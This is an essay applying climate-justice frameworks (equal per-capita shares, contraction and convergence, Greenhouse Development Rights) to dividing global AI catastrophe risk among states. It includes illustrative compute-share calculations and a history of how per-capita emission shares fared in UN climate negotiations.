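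The danger is equal for everyone only in the worst outcomes. A cyberattack or an engineered disease might kill far more people in some countries than in others. The benefits of AI will probably be unequal too, so people who gain little from it could have a stronger complaint about the risk than those who gain a lot. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point for dividing the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control, but less convincing for smaller disasters.

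### What an equal share could mean

Equal exposure to the risk does not determine what each person should receive. An equal share could be a licence to impose some risk on others, a right to be paid for facing the risk, or a vote on whether anyone may create it.

A licence is the closest equivalent of an emission right. The best argument for it is reciprocity, which is also why people accept some danger from traffic. Each driver puts other drivers at risk, but most drivers also gain from being able to drive. Under the illustrative allowance of 1,000 units a year, everyone would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Among 8 billion people, that is 8 million expected deaths, the average if the world could take the same gamble many times. An equal licence would let each person contribute 0.001 expected deaths to the total, as much as each person bears.

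But this reciprocity would be mostly theoretical, because only a few companies can build frontier AI. Most people would face the danger without being able to use their licences. They could sell the licences, but then the money would be what compensates them for the danger, and developers could pay them without giving them licences first.

Exposure to risk is also, by itself, a strange reason to let someone create risk. People who live downwind of a factory can reasonably demand damages or a say in whether it operates, but their exposure to its smoke does not give each of them a right to produce smoke.

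A claim to payment follows more directly, because if developers may create a risk at all, they should compensate the people who bear it. They would have to pay in advance, since nobody could collect damages after extinction. Caney's objection partly applies here. Money can buy many things, so a government trying to reduce inequality might reasonably give more of it to the poor. But compensation has a different purpose from redistribution, which is why a driver who injures a rich person still owes damages. Equal payments therefore make sense as compensation for equal exposure, even if they are not a good way to reduce poverty.

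Paying people to bear the risk cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Some people would refuse any sum, and a developer might offer payment only because it expects to become rich enough to pay everyone. A vote addresses this problem by letting those who face the danger help decide whether to allow it and how much. It also fits Caney's exception, since people would not ordinarily accept fewer votes on their own survival in exchange for more money. But a majority could impose on everyone a risk that a minority rejects. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent this, but it would let any one person stop all frontier development.

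Tradable units combine these ideas. A holder can use a unit as a licence, sell it for payment, or withhold it to make the total smaller. This flexibility is attractive, but it can hide that a right to object has become a right to endanger others. The difference matters for whether a government may sell its units, because a right to object is like a vote, and people usually think nobody should sell votes.

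### A reckless state and a small one

Suppose the state with 200 million people from the earlier example finds a developer willing to work there. Its government lets the company use all 25 of the state's units on a weapons project with few safeguards. The project would cause 200,000 expected deaths worldwide, only 5,000 of them among the state's own citizens.

If a share is a licence, other countries have no grounds for complaint until the project exceeds 25 units, even if the project is pointless. If a share is a claim to payment, the government or the company would at least have to compensate the 7.8 billion people abroad. But a reckless government with enough money could pay and carry on, so this system would still need a firm limit on the total risk. If a share is a vote, the other countries could block the project, but they might also approve it, for instance because several large countries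 want similar weapons. A treaty could reduce that danger by setting a maximum risk that no vote can raise.

Iceland, by contrast, has roughly 400,000 people and would receive 0.05 units, too few for any serious frontier project. If it cancelled its whole share, the world's permitted risk would fall only from 1,000 units to 999.95. As licences, the units would therefore give Icelanders almost no opportunity or protection, although each of them faces the same one-in-a-thousand chance of death as anyone in the United States.

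Payment would treat Icelanders much better. If developers paid $100 for each person exposed, Iceland would receive $40 million and the state with 200 million people would receive $20 billion, in proportion to the number of people who could die in each. Iceland might still be at a disadvantage, because a panel of experts who can check risk estimates costs about the same for a small country as for a large one.

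If votes were proportional to population, Iceland would have one in every 20,000, too few to affect most decisions. One vote per state would give each Icelander more than 3,000 times as much influence as each Indian. As a compromise, many European Union decisions need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A similar rule for AI would prevent a handful of very large countries from deciding for everyone, though Iceland could not block a decision alone.

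### People bear the risk but states hold the shares

If 1,000 units were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get one eight-millionth of a unit. No individual could run a frontier project with that share, check a project's safety, or negotiate with a large developer, so governments would probably hold the shares on behalf of their citizens.

Caney distinguishes the fundamental holder of a right, whose own interests justify it, from a derivative holder, which has the right only to protect someone else. For AI risk, the fundamental holder is a person, and the state is a derivative holder. A state with 200 million people gets 25 units because 200 million people could die. This is why a share should grow with population rather than territory, wealth or military power.

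Giving states an equal number of units per person would not ensure that each person had an equal say or received an equal benefit. If 55 per cent of those 200 million people support frontier AI and the government uses every unit, it also uses the shares of the 90 million people who object. A dictatorship would receive as many units as a democracy of the same size, even if its citizens had no say over them. A government might also sell units and keep the money or spend it on the army.

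Caney discusses a similar problem, that of unreliable trustees. The economist James Tobin favoured food rations that families could not trade, so that parents could not sell what their children needed. For a related reason, the philosopher Henry Shue has argued that some emission rights should be impossible to sell. An AI treaty could similarly set conditions on how governments decide what to do with their units, or require them to pass the money on to their citizens. But the governments whose citizens most needed these protections might be the least willing to accept them.

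### Greenhouse Development Rights

The main rival to equal shares is based on how much each country should contribute instead of how much it may emit. Tom Athanasiou and Paul Baer, who had earlier defended equal access to the atmosphere, developed it with Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008). They argued that poor people have a right to develop before they have to help pay for climate policy, and that everyone else should pay according to their capacity and responsibility.

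The calculation starts with an income threshold of $7,500 a year per person, adjusted for differences in prices. A country's capacity is its people's total income above this threshold. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, excluding those due to consumption below the threshold. The framework combines the country's shares of world capacity and world responsibility into a single percentage, which determines how much of the global effort it must undertake or pay for. On the framework's figures for 2010, the United States would bear about a third of the cost and India about half of one per cent.

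The framework deals with several objections to equal shares. Its calculation uses incomes within each country, so a rich Indian counts as rich even though India's average income is low. The framework also brings poverty into the decision about climate costs, as Caney wants, and does not assume that anyone owns the air.

A version for AI could divide the cost of safety research, inspections and compensation. Suppose these cost $100 billion a year, and the United States creates 60 per cent of the hazard and has 30 per cent of the world's capacity to pay. If both factors count equally, the United States would pay $45 billion. A state with 200 million people, no frontier developer and 1 per cent of capacity would pay $500 million. Under equal shares, that state would pay nothing and could sell its 25 units.

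The difference is larger for rich countries without frontier developers. Norway creates almost none of the danger and could sell its units under equal shares, but a rule based partly on capacity would make it contribute. Requiring a contribution is reasonable if the money pays for safety that benefits everyone. It is harder to justify if the money compensates people for risks that American and Chinese companies impose, because Norwegians face those risks too.

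Responsibility is also harder to calculate for AI than for carbon, because past risks that ended without disaster do not build up as emissions do. Governments would have to decide how much weight to give lasting effects, such as a dangerous model that others can copy or the wealth a developer gained from risky work. They would again have to rely on uncertain estimates of hazard.

Under Greenhouse Development Rights, governments choose a target before calculating each country's contribution, so the method would not determine how much AI risk to allow. A country that contributed more would not gain a right to create more danger. Governments could therefore combine this approach with the parts of the equality argument that apply best to AI. They could give people equal weight in choosing the limit, make developers compensate everyone equally for the remaining risk, and pay for common safety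 work according to responsibility and wealth. None of this would require giving countries tradable licences in proportion to their populations, although such licences might be a simpler way to collect the money.

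## Calculating each state's share

A state's equal share is the world allowance multiplied by its fraction of world population. It is harder to estimate how much risk each state creates now, which determines who would have to buy units. It is also harder to decide how fast shares should move from current use to equality. Contraction and convergence has a formula for that transition, but small choices within the formula shift a large number of units between states.

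### An example with 1,000 units

Suppose again that governments allow 1,000 risk units a year, and that each country creates risk in proportion to the AI compute on its territory. Both assumptions are invented. Compute is a crude measure of risk, but researchers at least publish national figures for it.

The newest figures are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The group estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The table assumes 1 per cent for India and rounds the population shares.

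| | Part of world population | Part of AI compute | Equal share (units) | Use (units) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | 42 | 720 | −678 |
| China | 17% | 10% | 170 | 100 | +70 |
| India | 18% | 1% | 180 | 10 | +170 |
| All others | 60.8% | 17% | 608 | 170 | +438 |

The state with 200 million people, in the last row, gets 25 units. Raupach and Davis measure how demanding a carbon quota is by how long it would last if the country kept emitting at its current rate. By that measure, the United States would use up its yearly share in three weeks, while China's would last about 20 months.

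The older estimate of 15 per cent for China would have left it close to balance. That estimate came from Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters up to May 2025, and such data cover only a small part of the world's chips. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the known clusters in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 had the computing power of about 1.4 million H100 chips in October 2025. Stanford University's AI institute puts the world total at 17.1 million (Stanford HAI, 2026).

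China's figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's compute. Using Stanford's world total, that range alone would put China's share of compute anywhere between 9 and 17 per cent. China might have about 75 units to sell at the low end of that range and none at the high end.

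### What compute does not measure

China's position also depends on what the regulator counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number, many of them weaker models. So China could be using 50, 100 or 180 units, and it would have to buy a few if the regulator counted chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that developers can rent many of these machines remotely, so a computer's location does not establish who uses it.

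Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, and much of that presumably runs existing products for their customers. Those products may create some risk, but a chip used to recommend videos should count for less than one used to train a frontier model.

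Frontier development is even more concentrated than compute. Poleg's *Old/New* adds up the estimated training compute of models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it at the frontier. The United States is also well ahead of China in the largest data centers. China has three of the top 60, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

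The cost of training frontier models keeps most other countries from doing it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* explains that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training one is the same for a small country as for a large one. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. If a regulator counted only frontier training, most of the 170 units of use that the example gives to "all others" would move to the United States and China.

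Equal amounts of compute can also produce different amounts of capability. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold increase in compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers selected its training data more carefully.

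The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that a state research institute found leading Chinese models to be 30.4 per cent more compute-efficient than American ones. The institute divided each model's score on an intelligence index by its training compute. This ratio probably overstates the efficiency of smaller models, since ten times the compute does not usually produce ten times the score, but the efficiency gap could still be real. If it is, a limit on compute alone would let Chinese developers reach a given capability with less compute.

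These corrections could turn China from a seller into a buyer, but the United States would still be a large buyer. It uses 17 times its equal share in the example, and even half that would be more than eight times its share.

### Moving from current use to equal shares

Contraction and convergence spreads the change over several years. Negotiators have four things to choose:

- The global path is the total that the world may use in each year.
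- The base year supplies the starting shares, which match each country's actual use.
- The convergence year is the first in which shares depend on population alone.
- An optional cut-off date stops later population growth from earning a larger share.

The Global Commons Institute, Aubrey Meyer's organisation, proposed the formula in the early 1990s, and Wittmann (2021), in *Resource Sharing Models*, sets it out alongside its rivals. It is a recursion, meaning that it calculates each year's share from the year before:

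share(t) = (1 − C) × share(t − 1) + C × population share

C is the weight on population, and it rises to 1 in the convergence year. In the linear version, C is the fraction of the convergence period that has passed, so over five years it takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The American share in the first year is therefore 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 4.2, or 58.4 per cent. In the second year it is 0.6 × 58.4 + 0.4 × 4.2, or 36.7 per cent.

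The exponential version delays most of the change:

C = exp(−a × (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of the period that has passed, and increasing a shifts more of the convergence towards the end. Meyer recommended a = 4, which he thought "gives an even balance".

LIMITS, a research project funded by the European Union, used a simpler method. Each year, it blends the population share with the base-year share rather than last year's share, so a linear C produces a straight line. The table shows the American percentage under each method and the total units the United States would receive if the allowance stayed at 1,000 a year.

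| Year | Recursion, linear C | Recursion, exponential C | Straight-line blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 51.4 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Units over five years | 1,234 | 2,184 | 1,566 |

All three start and end at the same point, but the United States gets 950 more units under the exponential recursion than under the linear one. That is nearly the whole world's allowance for one year.

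The recursion also closes the gap faster when the shares are recalculated more often, which matters more for AI than for carbon. Because danger from AI can change within months, a regulator might reasonably want monthly shares. But if it applied the linear recursion every month for five years, the American share would fall to 21 per cent by the end of the first year, compared with 58 per cent under yearly recalculation. Climate plans have the same problem over longer periods. With 50 yearly steps, the linear recursion closes more than 99.9 per cent of the gap by the halfway point, and the exponential one about 80 per cent. With five yearly steps, the exponential recursion closes only 30 per cent of the gap in the first three years, so Meyer's "even balance" does not hold for a short plan.

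The straight-line blend avoids this because it depends only on how much time has passed. Wittmann proves that if populations are frozen, each method can reproduce any result of the other with suitable weights. Negotiators would lose nothing by using the blend, and they could see more easily what they were agreeing to.

A variant from 2006, common but differentiated convergence, would change the outcome much more. Countries whose use per person is below a threshold, such as 95 per cent of the world average, receive what they expect to use, and only those above it have to converge. For carbon, this lets poor countries grow without giving them a surplus to sell. In the AI example, China, India and the other countries taken together are all below the threshold, so they would receive the 280 units that they already use. The United States would get the remaining 720 and keep them in the convergence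 year too, because no other country would be above the threshold. The state with 200 million people and no developer would receive nothing, so for AI, a rule against surpluses comes close to grandfathering.

### One blend for the whole period

Raupach and Davis leave out the yearly path. They divide the entire remaining carbon quota at once:

s = (1 − w) × use share + w × population share

The weight w stays fixed. At w = 0, each country's share of the total equals its share of current emissions, and at w = 1 it equals its share of world population. With w at 0.5 in the AI example, the United States would receive 38.1 per cent of the total, China 13.5 per cent and India 9.5 per cent. The state with 200 million people would get 12.5 units a year instead of 25.

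They favour a blend because shares based purely on population or purely on current emissions both look unworkable. With a quota for an even chance of staying below 2 °C, population shares would require emissions to fall eventually by 1.4 per cent a year in Africa and by more than 15 per cent a year in North America. Shares based on current emissions would make the rates similar everywhere but leave developing countries very little room to grow. Population shares are more workable if countries can trade them, because North America could buy part of what it needs. The objection to shares based on current levels also changes for AI. Poor countries need energy to develop, and until recently that meant fossil fuels, but few of them need to build frontier models.

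Wittmann shows that every gradual plan implies a value of w, the weight that population receives over the whole period. For the plans in the table, w is about 0.7 for the linear recursion, 0.6 for the straight line and 0.42 for the exponential recursion. Calculating w is a useful check on a diplomat's claim that a plan "reaches equality in five years", because under the exponential plan current use still counts for more than population over those five years.

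### Choosing the dates

A base year in the past is safer than one in the future. If governments announced in 2026 that shares would start from each country's use in 2028, every state would have a reason to build data centres first. A recent base year still favours the states that are expanding fastest. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. Starting from that figure instead of 72 would raise its first-year share under the linear plan from 58 to 63 per cent.

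Climate plans often allow decades for convergence, partly because power stations last for decades. Raupach and Davis calculate that existing power stations and other equipment in North America, Europe and China would emit more than those regions' equal shares of the 2 °C quota over their normal lifetimes. Long-lived equipment is a much weaker reason for slow convergence in AI. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in use today would make up less than a tenth of the total in two years, so a short convergence period would force little equipment out of use early.

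A long plan could also finish after the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, development at full speed takes 18 months. At the end of that period, the United States would still hold 69 per cent of the units under a 30-year straight-line plan, or 52 per cent under a five-year one. In both cases, population would have had little influence on the shares during the most dangerous part of development.

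If population shares are a claim to payment for facing the danger, this delay is hard to defend, because people bear the risk from the first day. Immediate equality would not force American data centres to close as long as other states were willing to sell units. But the United States would have to pay for most of its units from the start, which is presumably why it would ask for a later date.

Negotiators could also tie convergence to events instead of the calendar. One of Wittmann's weighting functions makes C depend on how far the world total has fallen. An AI treaty might do the same, or raise C whenever models passed an agreed test of capability. Shares would then change quickly if AI advanced quickly. But every state would gain or lose units depending on the test result, and so would have a reason to dispute it. A fixed date within two or three years would be cruder but much harder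 to manipulate.

### Whether the allowance should shrink

The risk from a constant annual allowance accumulates, even though no physical limit forces an allowance for AI risk to shrink, as one does for carbon. At 1,000 units a year, the probability of a catastrophe would be 4.9 per cent over 50 years and 9.5 per cent over a century. If the allowance instead fell by 10 per cent a year, the total would never exceed 10,000 units, or a probability of about 1 per cent. People who want humanity to survive for a very long time therefore have a good reason to insist on a falling allowance.

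However, a yearly limit that falls over time could encourage developers to do dangerous work early, because units would be most plentiful when developers know least about safety. A limit that started low and rose for a while, as safety methods improved, might create less danger for the same amount of progress. Governments could set a total for several decades and review the yearly limit as they learned more. They would have to make the total hard to change, because they could easily break a promise to use less risk later.

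The world might start far above its target. Three companies at the AI Futures Project's example limit would use 360,000 units a year. To reach a target of 1,000 in five years, the total would have to fall by about 69 per cent every year. For carbon, Raupach and Davis call mitigation rates of over 5 per cent a year very challenging.

Such a steep contraction would also weaken convergence, because most of the units would be available in the first year, when shares still reflected current use. The linear recursion gives the United States 25 per cent of the five-year total if the allowance is constant, but 50 per cent if the allowance falls from 360,000 to 1,000. Buyer states could accept an early convergence year and still receive half of all the permitted risk, so seller states would need to consider the contraction and convergence paths together.

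### Population growth and the cut-off date

Critics of contraction and convergence object that it rewards countries for having more people. A government that wanted more emission rights could encourage larger families, or at least stop supporting family planning. The Global Commons Institute responded by adding a cut-off date to its model, after which population growth no longer increases a country's share.

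For AI, the reward for population growth would probably be too small to affect any government's policy. If developers paid $100 a year for each person exposed, a government would receive $100 a year for each additional child, far less than it costs to raise one. A much higher payment could change that, but a government would still have to wait years for population growth to make a noticeable difference. It could gain more quickly by exaggerating its population, so the scheme would need population figures from a body that no single state controls.

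A cut-off matters little over a short period. Suppose that the state with 200 million people grows by 2 per cent a year while the world's population of 8 billion grows by 0.8 per cent. Its equal share would rise from 25 units to 26.5 after five years, and to almost 36 after thirty. A five-year plan could therefore use current populations and update the figures.

Over thirty years, freezing the population count would deprive this state of almost a third of its share. It would also conflict with the best argument for equal shares, that everyone who faces the danger counts equally. A child born after the cut-off could die in the same catastrophe but would add nothing to the country's share. China, whose population is falling, would benefit from an early cut-off, and many African countries would lose.

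Raupach and Davis avoid part of this problem by using each country's projected population around the time the world reaches nine billion people. A projection made before the agreement includes growth that demographers already expect, such as in a country with many young people, but does not reward a government for changing its policy afterwards. For a long-lasting AI scheme, that would be fairer than using each country's population on the day of signature.

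## Why equal per-capita shares never became binding climate law

Governments discussed equal emissions per person before they had a climate treaty. In 1991, the Indian negotiator Chandrasekhar Dasgupta introduced a draft under which emissions per person would fall in industrialised countries and rise in developing ones until they met at a common ceiling. Every state would promise to stay below the ceiling, though the promise would affect developing countries only once they reached it. Chakravarthi Raghavan, who reported on the talks, wrote that China welcomed the draft, Vanuatu gave it broad support on behalf of 34 small island countries, and France expressed "objective sympathy" for such ceilings.

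The 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) has no such ceiling. Its preamble notes that emissions per person in developing countries are still relatively low, and under Article 3, governments should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities". Neither passage sets an emissions allowance for any country. According to *Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities*, later climate treaties don't list the criteria for a fair share either, although negotiators have suggested several, including past emissions, emissions per person and ability to pay.

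### The dispute at Kyoto

In April 1995, governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate stronger limits for industrialised countries and to exempt developing countries from new commitments. This agreement, the Berlin Mandate, postponed the question of shares, because nobody has to divide a world total if only some countries have limits. Aubrey Meyer, the campaigner for contraction and convergence, thought this was a mistake. *Support Grows For Equity-Based Global Warming Plan* (Meyer and Weir, 2006) quotes an Indian government statement that also called for per-capita convergence and warned that without it, tradable quotas might make matters worse.

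The US Senate objected to the exemption for a different reason. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Congressional Record (1997) describes the measure as non-binding, but President Clinton could not ignore it because the Senate has to approve treaties.

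Meyer and Weir count this resolution as unexpected support for contraction and convergence. They have a point, because the plan would have given India and China limits from the start, and the resolution did not require those limits to be below current emissions. But the plan would also have made the United States buy emission rights from poorer countries, and many senators would presumably have argued that this would seriously harm the economy.

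When the two sides met in Kyoto that December, the United States wanted countries with emission limits to be able to trade them. The main bloc of developing countries, the G-77 and China, opposed trading, partly because it implied that somebody already owned a right to emit. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) recounts that the argument was most intense at about half past three on the last morning. India proposed that the trading rules include an "equitable allocation of initial entitlements", and seven countries supported the amendment. Zimbabwe asked for a global ceiling on entitlements based on contraction and convergence. China called equitable rules a matter of human rights. The American delegate said that India's proposal would make the system unworkable, but that both it and Zimbabwe's contained elements governments might wish to address later.

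Raúl Estrada Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, warned delegates that they might "blow up" the whole agreement and suspended the meeting. After the break he moved emissions trading into a separate article, which allowed industrialised countries to trade, left the rules to a later conference and did not mention entitlements. India made a last attempt to have the accompanying decision refer to emission allowances, but Estrada declared the text adopted without changes.

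The Kyoto Protocol based each industrialised country's limit on its own past emissions, usually those of 1990, an approach called grandfathering. The limits ranged from an 8 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase.

Developing countries did get two concessions on paper in Marrakesh. The UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001) states that Kyoto gave industrialised countries no "right, title or entitlement" to emissions, and that they should cut emissions in a way that helps to narrow "per capita differences". But it also lets these countries meet their targets with allowances bought from one another, even though the allowances officially give them no right to emit, and it sets no amount or deadline for narrowing the differences.

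### Who supported contraction and convergence

By 2006, according to Meyer and Weir, contraction and convergence had been the official position of the Africa Group, the African countries' negotiating bloc, for ten years. Albert Mumma (2000), in *The Poverty of Africa's Position at the Climate Change Convention Negotiations*, argued instead that Africa had a "lack of position". Events at Kyoto fit Mumma's account better. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names no African delegation that spoke in support of Zimbabwe's version, and African countries also disagreed about emissions trading itself. Uganda and Nigeria wanted to delete the paragraph that allowed it, while Zimbabwe and Zambia were willing to keep it if governments agreed on rules first. The Africa Group may well have endorsed the plan, but its members did not press for it together at Kyoto.

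Support in rich countries grew over the next decade. The campaign collected its endorsements in the Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*. In 2003 Joke Waller-Hunter, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said that meeting the convention's goal "inevitably requires" contraction and convergence. But the collection makes the support look broader than it was. It includes, for example, a page from a World Bank report that only describes both the plan and a rival proposal, Greenhouse Development Rights.

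Some supporters of equal per-capita shares also meant different things by them. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, said in 2008 that she could not imagine emerging economies ever being allowed to emit more per person than industrialised ones. State of the Planet (2009) reports that India's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, promised that India would stay within that limit and asked, "if that's not a cap, what is?" Neither statement would give India surplus allowances to sell before per-person emissions converged, so Merkel and Saran could agree on where emissions should eventually meet without agreeing on who should pay whom until then.

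Ross Garnaut, an economist who advised Australia's national and state governments, made contraction and convergence the core of his 2008 review's proposals for an international agreement, with entitlements that countries could trade. The Garnaut Climate Change Review's *C&C in Garnaut Report* calls the convergence date "the main equity lever".

### From carbon budgets to national pledges

Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, governments were negotiating a long-term global emissions target, and several developing countries wanted to settle first how to share the total. China objected to a rule that only required countries' yearly emissions per person to converge. In slides for the talks, published by the UNFCCC, it argued that such a rule leaves a country less room to emit the later it begins to develop. China wanted to compare each country's emissions per person since 1850.

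*The equitable sharing of atmospheric and development space* (Khor 2020, first published in 2010) shows how much counting past emissions changes an equal per-capita allocation. It uses a world budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010 to 2050. Industrialised countries had about 16 per cent of the population, so an equal share would give them 120 billion tonnes. But they had already emitted 568 billion tonnes more than their equal share since 1850. Subtracting that debt reduces their allocation to minus 448 billion tonnes and raises that of developing countries to 1,198 billion.

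Rich countries' main proposal was to halve world emissions and cut their own by 80 per cent by 2050, both from 1990 levels. Khor calculates that, even with the larger cut by rich countries, developing countries would have had to cut their emissions per person from 2.9 tonnes to 1.5. The Copenhagen Accord left out both targets.

A year later, in Cancún, governments agreed to consider when world emissions should peak, based on science and "equitable access to sustainable development". Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, had promoted this phrase as an alternative to equal access to atmospheric space. The phrase can cover money, technology and extra time, so it partly answers Caney's objection that people need energy and development more than they need emissions. But nobody can divide access to sustainable development into tonnes, so a country cannot show that it has received less than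 its share.

India kept making the older argument. At Durban in 2011, it refused to adopt a text that lacked a clear reference to equity, according to Millennium Post's *Walking the talk on equity*. India was isolated because the European Union had joined the poorest countries and the small island states in calling for a binding agreement that covered everyone. Sanwal's *Climate negotiations* explains that during the Paris conference of 2015, Prime Minister Narendra Modi still wanted emission cuts to reflect the "carbon space" each country occupied.

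By then negotiators had chosen another method. In a guide published by IIED (2021), a former co-chair of the talks recalls proposing the 2013 Warsaw decision that introduced nationally determined contributions, which are pledges in which each government decides for itself what it will do. The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit a new pledge every five years but does not require them to achieve it, and it has no formula for what a pledge should contain. The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, left this system in place.

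Equal shares are now used mainly as one way to judge whether a country's climate pledge is fair. A memo on fair shares by IGSD (2023) lists equal allowances per person alongside other principles, such as countries' capability and the cost of cutting emissions. *Justice in climate cooperation*, a 2025 column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, proposes that every country plan to emit an average of three tonnes per person a year until its net-zero date, when it would remove as much carbon dioxide as it emits.

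### Why governments rejected equal shares

Equal shares would have been expensive for rich countries. Khor quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who valued the world's yearly emission rights at $1.2 trillion, or 30 billion tonnes at $40 a tonne. Rich countries would have had to buy only the rights they needed beyond their own share. If they had 16 per cent of the population and 40 per cent of emissions, they would have had to buy 7.2 billion tonnes for about $290 billion a year. Payments for the historical debt Khor describes would come to roughly $600 billion a year for 40 years. At Copenhagen, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020.

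Bargaining power also helps explain the outcome. A late convergence date would have kept the early payments small, and governments accepted a large tradable surplus for countries whose support they needed. Russia and Eastern Europe received allowances based on their 1990 emissions, although their emissions had since fallen by about 30 per cent, according to Millennium Post's *Climate change*. After the United States withdrew, Kyoto could not take effect without Russia, while India had no comparable power to block it.

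American opposition was decisive in 1997. When a journalist asked a US official about equal shares, the official replied, "To me this is global communism", according to Down To Earth's *Kyoto's ghost will return*. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 partly because it did not limit India and China, as Global Issues' *COP3—Kyoto Protocol Climate Conference* reports. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* gives the same reason for the Senate never ratifying it. But contraction and convergence would have limited both countries, and American negotiators did not take it up, so they seem to have objected to the size of the shares as well as to the two countries' exemption. Even after Kyoto took effect without the United States in 2005, the remaining members did not adopt population shares.

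Developing countries also distrusted any limit on themselves. At Kyoto, New Zealand suggested that developing countries accept binding limits in a later period if industrialised countries met their own targets first. The G-77's spokesperson answered "no". India and China also opposed an article that would have let developing countries volunteer for limits. China said voluntary limits would still fix a level for their emissions, and Uganda predicted that the commitments would not stay voluntary. Saran later argued that capping India's emissions would amount to capping its growth, and the Centre for Policy Research (2021) also attributes India's position to fear of economic hardship.

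This distrust was awkward for supporters of equal shares, because an equal share is also a limit. India had accepted this in its 1991 draft, but by 1997 it was asking for equal entitlements while rejecting every route to a cap of its own. Down To Earth, which supported equal shares, complained that ministers from developing countries talked about equity at Kyoto without presenting a worked-out scheme. The demand for equality had probably become more useful for refusing limits than for sharing them.

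Another serious objection was that equal shares would be unfair to poor countries. Khor points out that rich countries used cheap fossil fuels to build their roads, power stations and industries. They might be able to cut emissions to one tonne per person and stay rich, while a poor country already at one tonne might stay poor. Khor suggests multiplying the shares of much poorer countries by five or ten. Selling unused emission rights would help such a country only if the money paid for the cleaner energy it needed.

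China's growth then divided the developing countries. Its emissions rose from 2.9 tonnes per person in 1995 to 8.4 in 2023, according to Business Standard. India's were still only 2.1 tonnes in 2023, while Australia's were 14.5, according to The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation*. If each country's share had been three tonnes per person, China could have sold a little of its share in 1995. By 2023 it would have needed almost three times its share, while India could still have sold some. This helps explain why China preferred to count emissions since 1850.

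Sunita Narain, who had helped start the campaign for equal shares, blamed rich countries for the split. In D+C, she described how they offered money to vulnerable countries at Copenhagen and pressed emerging economies to accept limits, which she called "bribe and divide". But the small island states had their own reasons to change sides. They had supported India's draft in 1991, when China's emissions were still low, and rising seas threatened them no matter who produced the emissions. The split explains the failures after about 2005 better than it explains Kyoto, where China and India took the same side.

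Finally, nobody could have enforced equal shares against the largest emitters. Down To Earth observed that trade sanctions work only when a powerful country applies them to a weaker one, and asked who could punish the United States, Japan or the European Union. In 2011 Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto target, announced that it would leave the protocol, and it faced no penalty. The lack of a reliable enforcer is a good reason to think that many governments would have broken a rule of equal shares, but it explains less well why they never adopted such a rule, since they had signed Kyoto without an enforcer.

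### Courts and national carbon budgets

Population shares have had more influence on national policy. Adair Turner, who chaired the British government's climate committee, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the core of the UK's Climate Change Act "is contract and converge". He could not imagine a fair and workable world agreement without roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century. The Act set a binding target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, which Parliament raised to net zero in 2019. If every country reached net zero, net emissions per person would be equal everywhere, but no one would have unused rights to sell.

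German judges have used a population share more directly. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for Germany from 2020, which a government advisory council had derived from the country's share of world population. The court found that German law would let the country emit almost all of this by 2030, leaving less than a billion tonnes for later. It ordered the legislature to set out how emissions would fall after 2030, so that younger people would not have to bear most of the burden. The judges did not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a legal limit, because the calculation involved scientific uncertainty and choices about fairness.

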